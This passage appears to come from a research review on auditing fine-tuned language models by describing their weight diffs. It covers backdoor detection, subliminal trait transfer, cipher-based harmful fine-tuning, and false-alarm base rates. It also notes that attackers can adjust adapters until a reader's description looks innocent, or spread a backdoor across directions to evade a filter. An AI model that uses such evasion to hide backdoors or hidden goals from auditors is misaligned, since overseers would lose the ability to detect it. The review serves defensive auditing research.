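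Full-parameter diffs can still be read despite these differences. DIT named most hidden topics in fully fine-tuned Gemma models, though it did much worse on Qwen, and *LoRAcles* reports some successes. Khilar's 14 backdoors also came from full-parameter fine-tuning, with only the token embeddings kept fixed. But these were all narrow changes made by training on examples, so they are weak evidence about a long reinforcement-learning run, whose effects may be spread over many skills.

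### Differences between two fine-tunes

A company that updates its assistant every month may care more about what changed since the previous version than about how the model differs from its base. Goel and colleagues chose the term "weight diff" over "weight update" so that it would cover the difference between two fine-tunes of the same base, but they did not test DIT on such a pair. There is no known test of a LoRAcle on one either. Comparing replies does work across versions, as Kempf and colleagues showed with two releases of Gemini.

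Describing each version separately and comparing the descriptions can easily miss a small change. Suppose the strengths of three learned behaviours are (10, 4, 0) in last month's version and (10, 4, 2) in this month's. A reader that reports only the most salient behaviour gives the same description for both. Subtracting the first version's diff from the second's leaves (0, 0, 2), which contains only the new behaviour.

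In practice, if the company trained both versions from the base model, the subtraction would also leave random differences between the two runs. Different training settings can also make one diff larger than the other throughout. In Khilar's tests, such a size mismatch caused false alarms on 2 of 6 harmless models. Rescaling the diffs to the same overall size removed the false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoor.

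With DIT, attaching the difference to the base model produces weights of M + ΔW₂ − ΔW₁, which belong to neither version. A new behaviour that builds on something both versions learned may not appear in the resulting model. Attaching the difference to last month's version would recreate this month's exactly, but the DIT adapter would then have to ignore everything the older version had learned, which would probably require training it on pairs of successive versions.

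### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A description of the training data would miss a trait acquired through subliminal learning, such as a preference for wolves learned from lists of numbers. Nief and colleagues argue that this effect is an artefact of LoRA, because it was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full-parameter fine-tuning. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank.

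Other researchers have since found subliminal learning at every rank they tested, from 2 to 256, and in full-parameter fine-tuning. They point out that Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. With a suitable rate, low-rank students acquired the trait from 10,000 examples. Higher ranks needed more data, and full-parameter students needed up to a million examples to come close to the LoRA students. Training a high-rank student 40 times on the same 10,000 examples worked less well than training it twice on 25,800 different examples.

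So "artefact" is too strong, although Nief and colleagues' results still hold for their settings. Full-parameter fine-tuning on a large dataset does not guarantee that a model is free of hidden traits.

Readers have had some success with these traits. The Activation Difference Lens revealed a love of cats in one model, and *LoRAcles* reports that its readers can detect subliminal learning from the weights. Nief and colleagues found that, at ranks below 64, the adapter's strongest singular direction was enough to reproduce most of the effect. This may explain the LoRAcles result, because LoRAcles receive the strongest directions first. The trait may be harder to detect in a full-parameter diff, and cds-jb's *Qwen3-14B Full-FT Subliminal & Taboo Organisms* provides fully fine-tuned models for testing this.

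A description can identify a trait correctly but omit when it appears. Nief and colleagues trained a rank-8 student with a system prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about its favourite animal, compared with 0.9% when tested with Qwen's default prompt. "Prefers wolves" is therefore an accurate description of the student only when it is given the ChatGPT prompt.

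### Skills and small shifts in probability

Some changes may have no short equivalent in words. A recovered skill document can improve a model because the original skill was a set of written instructions, but mental arithmetic is a different kind of skill. The description "multiplies four-digit numbers accurately" could be true of a fine-tuned model, yet adding it to the base model's prompt would probably not make the base model multiply much better. A true description could therefore fail the test of reproducing the behaviour. This argument rests on how such skills seem to work, and direct experiments are lacking.

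Ward and colleagues labeled parts of a reasoning adapter, including one that responds to the numbers that mark positions in molecule names. Even a complete list of such labels would not explain how the model solves a chemistry problem.

Reinforcement learning may mostly change how often a model uses abilities it already has. On a set of 30 mathematics problems, Verma's training raised the success rate on a single attempt by 2.1 percentage points. When each model had 64 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 19 and the base model 20. A difference of one problem is weak evidence, but the results gave no sign that the model had learned to solve anything new. A description could capture the model's greater consistency, but not which of many possible steps it now preferred in each situation.

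Verma also measured how training changed the probabilities of 2,048 tokens in solutions written by the base model. Just 5% of the tokens accounted for half the total change, and most of these were at positions where the base model's next-token predictions had been uncertain. Verma takes this as evidence that reinforcement learning works at decision points.

The arithmetic of probabilities explains part of this pattern. Suppose training raises a token's score by 0.5 and leaves the other scores unchanged. A token with a probability of 50% would rise to 62%, but one at 99% would rise only to 99.4%. Small changes to the weights of almost any kind would therefore have their largest effects where the model was unsure. An exact account of the change would still need the context and the new probabilities for each of about 100 tokens, and it would cover only these few solutions.

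Small shifts can also be invisible in a model's answers. In a later experiment on subliminal learning, a fully fine-tuned student's probability of naming a cat as its favourite animal rose steadily from the start of training. But for about a thousand steps it almost never gave that answer, because the sampling method discards unlikely tokens. During that time, "shows no preference for cats" would have correctly described its answers, although the preference was already growing.

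## How could these descriptions be used to audit a fine-tuned model?

Auditing a fine-tuned model means checking whether training gave it behaviour that nobody asked for. Descriptions of weight diffs often contain false claims and rarely identify the inputs that trigger a behaviour, so an auditor can use them to decide what to investigate but not to reach a conclusion. The methods an auditor can use depend on what they have access to.

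### Three kinds of auditor

A developer checking its own fine-tune can use any of the methods because it has the training data, both models and the weight diff. Its main concern is side effects, such as lost safety guardrails. If it fine-tunes only occasionally, it should probably start by comparing the two models' replies and next-token scores, which doesn't require a trained reader.

A service that fine-tunes models for customers has the same access, but the customer may have disguised the purpose of the data. The service usually offers a few base models and produces many fine-tunes of each, so training a reader is more worthwhile.

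Someone who downloads an adapter can usually get the base model too, but often not the training data. They can analyze the adapter's weights, run the base and fine-tuned models, or use a reader that someone else has published for that base model.

### When the customer may be an attacker

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) studied how a fine-tuning service could detect harmful fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned GPT models in eight harmful ways and five harmless ones. The examples in each harmful dataset looked innocent individually, so ordinary content filters passed them. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 investigated each model and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran 20 audits per model with each set of tools and set the alarm threshold so that about 1% of the audits of harmless models raised an alarm.

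| What the agent could use | Audits of harmful models that raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| Both models | 1.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Both models and the data | 20.3% |
| The same, plus a test of 330 harmful requests that it could adapt | 47.7% |
| The same, plus summaries of the data and a tool for running Python | 56.2% |

Adapting the test matters because many of the models misbehave only under certain conditions. In one audit, the agent worked out a cipher from three training examples, encoded a question about making a bomb, and got an encoded answer. The original model gave only a confused reply to the question.

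The false alarm rate is less certain than it looks in the table because it comes from 100 audits of only five harmless models, so 1% is a single audit. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms, the detection rate with the fullest set of tools dropped from 56.2% to 6.2%. Some of the false alarms may have been partly right, since harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

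None of the agent's tools described the weight diff. An introspection adapter could be a useful addition. It can report that a model complies with harmful requests, but not that those requests must be encoded in a cipher. An agent that also had the training data, where the cipher appears but the harm isn't apparent, would know to send the model harmful requests encoded in that cipher.

### One audit, step by step

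Suppose a company downloads an adapter meant to answer questions about home insurance. The adapter and all the numbers in this example are invented. Before reading any description, the auditor writes down that the adapter should make the model explain insurance terms clearly and favour no insurer.

The auditor then gets descriptions from a LoRAcle, which takes the weight diff as input, and from *Diff Mining*, which runs both models and lists tokens. Because these methods work differently, they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Two LoRAcles trained on the same documents would be a poorer choice, since they could easily share errors.

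According to the LoRAcle's description, the fine-tuned model explains insurance terms, recommends an insurer called Halden, discourages flood claims and warns about phishing. The *Diff Mining* list includes "premium" and "Marlow", the name of another insurer, but not "Halden". The auditor treats each of these as a hypothesis. The auditor also runs both methods on ten unrelated adapters as a wrong-adapter control. For each claim, the auditor then sends 100 suitable questions to M and M' and counts the replies that fit it.

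| Claim | Unrelated adapters with the same claim | M | M' | Entry in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains insurance terms | 0 of 10 | 35 | 90 | Confirmed, intended |
| Recommends Halden | 0 of 10 | 1 | 1 | Not confirmed |
| Recommends Marlow | 0 of 10 | 1 | 38 | Confirmed, not intended |
| Discourages flood claims | 0 of 10 | 4 | 5 | Not confirmed |
| Warns about phishing | 7 of 10 | 12 | 12 | Not confirmed, probably a habit of the reader |

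The description identified the right behaviour but gave the wrong name, as can happen with LoRAcles. The token "Marlow" alone would not have shown that the model recommends the company, but the two results together led to the right test.

The auditor keeps the statement about flood claims in the record as "not confirmed" rather than "false", because the model might discourage such claims only for certain postcodes, and the 100 questions may not have included one. If a customer complains later, an investigator can use the record to see which questions the auditor tried and where to look next.

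### An audit that starts from a brief

The closest published experiment to this kind of outside audit is probably *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* Its reviewer, GPT-6 Astra, receives a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change, six example tasks, and a one-page summary of the weight diff. The summary lists the tokens that the change affects most and compares them with harmless fine-tunes of the same base. For a backdoored model, one row shows that the change promotes "invalid" where the model is about to write "test" at the end of a web address. None of the 22 harmless fine-tunes does this.

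The brief is useful because the same change can be either an attack or what the customer requested. For example, a company might have asked its supplier to move all its addresses to a new domain. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 fully fine-tuned models with the backdoor when the brief ruled out changes of address, 42 when it allowed a move to some other domain, and only one when it allowed exactly this change.

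The experiment also included a control similar to the wrong-adapter control. Removing the rows that revealed the backdoor reduced the number of flagged models from 41 to zero, while removing the same number of other rows did not change it. So the reviewer was relying on the rows that revealed the backdoor rather than on the page looking odd in general.

It is less clear how much the language model contributed, because a short script that looks for new words in web addresses also flagged 40 of the 47 models. The script wrongly flagged 26 of 320 harmless models, though, while the reviewer wrongly flagged 7. The summary was also designed with this backdoor in mind. The reviewer flagged only two of 16 models with harmful changes that a different language model had proposed, so its success on address changes is weak evidence that it would catch attacks nobody anticipated.

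### A large cost once, a small one each time

Trained readers take a lot of work to prepare. Diff Interpretation Tuning and LoRAcles have used thousands of training models for each base model, and introspection adapters have used hundreds. Shenoy and colleagues list this upfront work as a limitation of their method. Once the adapter exists, applying it to another fine-tune takes only a few questions.

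The cost per audit depends on how many fine-tuned models share a base model. If a reader cost $10,000 to prepare and $1 to use (invented figures), auditing one model would cost $10,001, while auditing 1,000 would cost $11 each. A new base model would incur the full preparation cost again.

The one-page summaries avoid most of this work. They require a few dozen harmless fine-tunes for comparison but no backdoored ones, and the typical review took 11.7 seconds. However, the main experiment used a model with only 270 million parameters, and making the comparison models would take far more compute for a large model.

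### Why most alarms can be false

Because a reader takes little compute to run, auditors may want to run one on every adapter in a public collection. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 adapters are harmful, and that a reader flags 60% of the harmful ones and 15% of the others. It would raise 6 true alarms and about 149 false ones (15% of 990), so only about 4% of its alarms would be right. These numbers are invented, but false alarms can outnumber true ones whenever harmful adapters are rare.

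Another test can help if its mistakes are independent of the reader's, meaning that it is no more likely to misjudge an adapter that the reader misjudged than any other adapter. The table shows what happens if the auditor acts only when both the reader and the test flag the adapter.

| Procedure | Harmful adapters flagged, of 10 | Harmless adapters flagged, of 990 | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
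| The reader alone | 6 | 149 | 4% |
| The reader and an independent test with the same error rates | 3.6 | 22 | 14% |
| The reader and an independent test that flags 90% of harmful and 1% of harmless adapters | 5.4 | 1.5 | 78% |

The calculation is easier with odds. The odds that an adapter is harmful start at 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. Each alarm multiplies them by the ratio of the two flagging rates, which for the reader is 60/15 = 4. One alarm raises the odds to 4 to 99, and a second from a test with the same rates raises them to 16 to 99. An alarm from the stricter test raises the odds much more because its ratio is 90, mostly due to its low false alarm rate.

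Prompting the model to see whether it shows the described behaviour could be a test of this stricter kind, because a harmless model will rarely show a specific harmful behaviour that M lacks. However, the test would catch far fewer than 90% of the harmful adapters if their behaviour depends on unknown triggers.

Repeating the same method does not independently test its result. In the experiment with one-page summaries, the researchers had 31 pages reviewed twice, and each page got the same verdict both times. Five of the seven false alarms on ordinary harmless models also recurred when the reviewer received a different brief. Those pages were misleading in some way, so reviewing them again would not have exposed the error.

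Published error rates lead to the same problem, though somewhat less severely. If 1% of models were harmful, 28% of the alarms from the one-page summaries would be right, and 36% of those from Egler and colleagues' agent. Both figures assume the error rates would be the same on real models.

Audits with known answers can easily hide false positives. The best-known is a game that Marks and colleagues published in March 2025, in which a team of investigators had to identify the hidden objective of a model trained to have one. As Egler and colleagues point out, the model in the game was always misaligned, and the investigators only had to find out how. An auditing service doesn't know beforehand whether a customer's model is harmful. An introspection adapter that names 16 of the 52 hidden habits of a replica of the game's model is clearly detecting real habits, but the result doesn't show how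 many it would invent for a harmless model.

### Screening adapters before describing them

A large collection may call for a cheap first filter that does not produce a description at all. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built one on the idea that a backdoor concentrates the weight change in fewer directions than ordinary training does. For each of four attention matrices in one layer, they compute five statistics:

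- the largest singular value
- the overall size of the change
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all of them
- the entropy of the singular values, which is high when they are similar in size
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme

For example, a matrix with singular values 8, 1 and 1 has 80% of the sum in its strongest direction and an entropy of 0.64. One with values 4, 3 and 3 has 40% and an entropy of 1.09. The filter would tend to treat the more concentrated matrix as more suspicious. A simple classifier combines the resulting 20 numbers into a score.

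The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters. They tested each on 50 new harmless adapters and 50 new backdoored ones, and all three labelled every adapter correctly.

The classifier flagged none of the 50 harmless adapters, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag nearly 60 of the 990 harmless adapters in the earlier example. The test was also fairly easy. The backdoors used the same two kinds of trigger as in training, and the researchers applied the adapters at layer 21, the layer the classifier analyzes. The harmless adapters had learned ordinary tasks such as answering questions and writing code. An adapter with a narrow but harmless rule, such as adding a company's name to every letter, might have the same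 concentrated pattern as a backdoor.

An auditor also can't tell from a score what the backdoor does. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used the logit lens on the strongest direction of one matrix to check whether the attacker's chosen output appeared among the top 20 tokens. The output's average rank was 4.75 when 5% of the training examples contained the backdoor, but it was usually missing from the top 20 when only 1% did. The filter can therefore detect a backdoor whose effect can't be read this way, and an auditor would need another method to describe it.

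The failure of the one-page summaries on backdoored adapters is consistent with this result, because the filter learned from labelled examples of the attacks it had to find and the summaries used none. An auditor facing a new kind of attack may not have such examples.

### What developers have published

The closest known example from a developer's own release process compares activations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that staff used a sparse autoencoder to find the features whose activity changed most between successive training stages. Features related to uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on tests of honesty. Features related to AI in science fiction became less active on tests that tempt the model to misbehave, which may mean the model associates those scenarios less with fiction.

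The staff found no particularly concerning patterns. The same analysis of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had shown a sharp rise in features for recognizing that it was being tested. Such comparisons can reveal changes that matter to a safety assessment, but here people inspected individual features and then named the changes themselves. The card's section on these comparisons includes no description of a weight diff.

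Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) proposes using a crosscoder to monitor models as they are updated. Its example is an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic, which the tool might have caught before release. The tool can also compare models with different architectures, whose weights cannot be subtracted from each other. A single comparison can produce thousands of features, of which only a few may matter. The researchers test a feature by turning it up or down while the model runs. Suppressing one in Qwen3-8B made the model discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, a topic it otherwise refuses to discuss. As of March 2026, they had tried the tool only on open models and not on the most advanced ones.

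A developer that hires an outside auditor would have to give it access to the weights before the auditor could use methods that read a weight diff.

### Why silence is weak evidence

In the example of 1,000 adapters, the reader leaves 4 of the harmful ones and 841 of the others unflagged. Passing the test therefore gives only a little reassurance, because it lowers the chance that an adapter is harmful from 1% to about 0.5%.

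For a particular kind of attack, an auditor may learn nothing from a reviewer raising no concerns. The reviewer with the one-page summaries raised no concerns about any LoRA adapter in the test, whether harmless or backdoored.

The reviewer can also miss a model whose page contains evidence. Of the seven fully fine-tuned models that the reviewer missed, six had the word "invalid" on their page, usually in only one or two rows. An auditor with time to spare could follow up such weak signs, but this would produce more false alarms.

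Trained readers have had little practice reporting that they found nothing, so when they flag no harm, they usually still give a harmless-sounding description. That description may cover only the most obvious change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that a lack of observed failures in behavioural tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

An attacker may also prepare for the audit by running a published reader on an adapter and adjusting the training until the description looks innocent. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could avoid their filter by spreading a backdoor over more directions, though this might make the backdoor less effective. Neither their study nor the experiment with one-page summaries included an attacker who knew the method.

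If the reader reports no hidden behaviour, an auditor can judge how much that result means by testing how often the reader detects a known one. The auditor plants a known behaviour in several fine-tunes similar to the one under audit and runs the reader on them. If the reader finds it in 18 of 20, then finding nothing in the real model is good evidence against a behaviour of that kind, planted in a similar way. If the reader finds it in only 2 of 20, the auditor should record the result as inconclusive.
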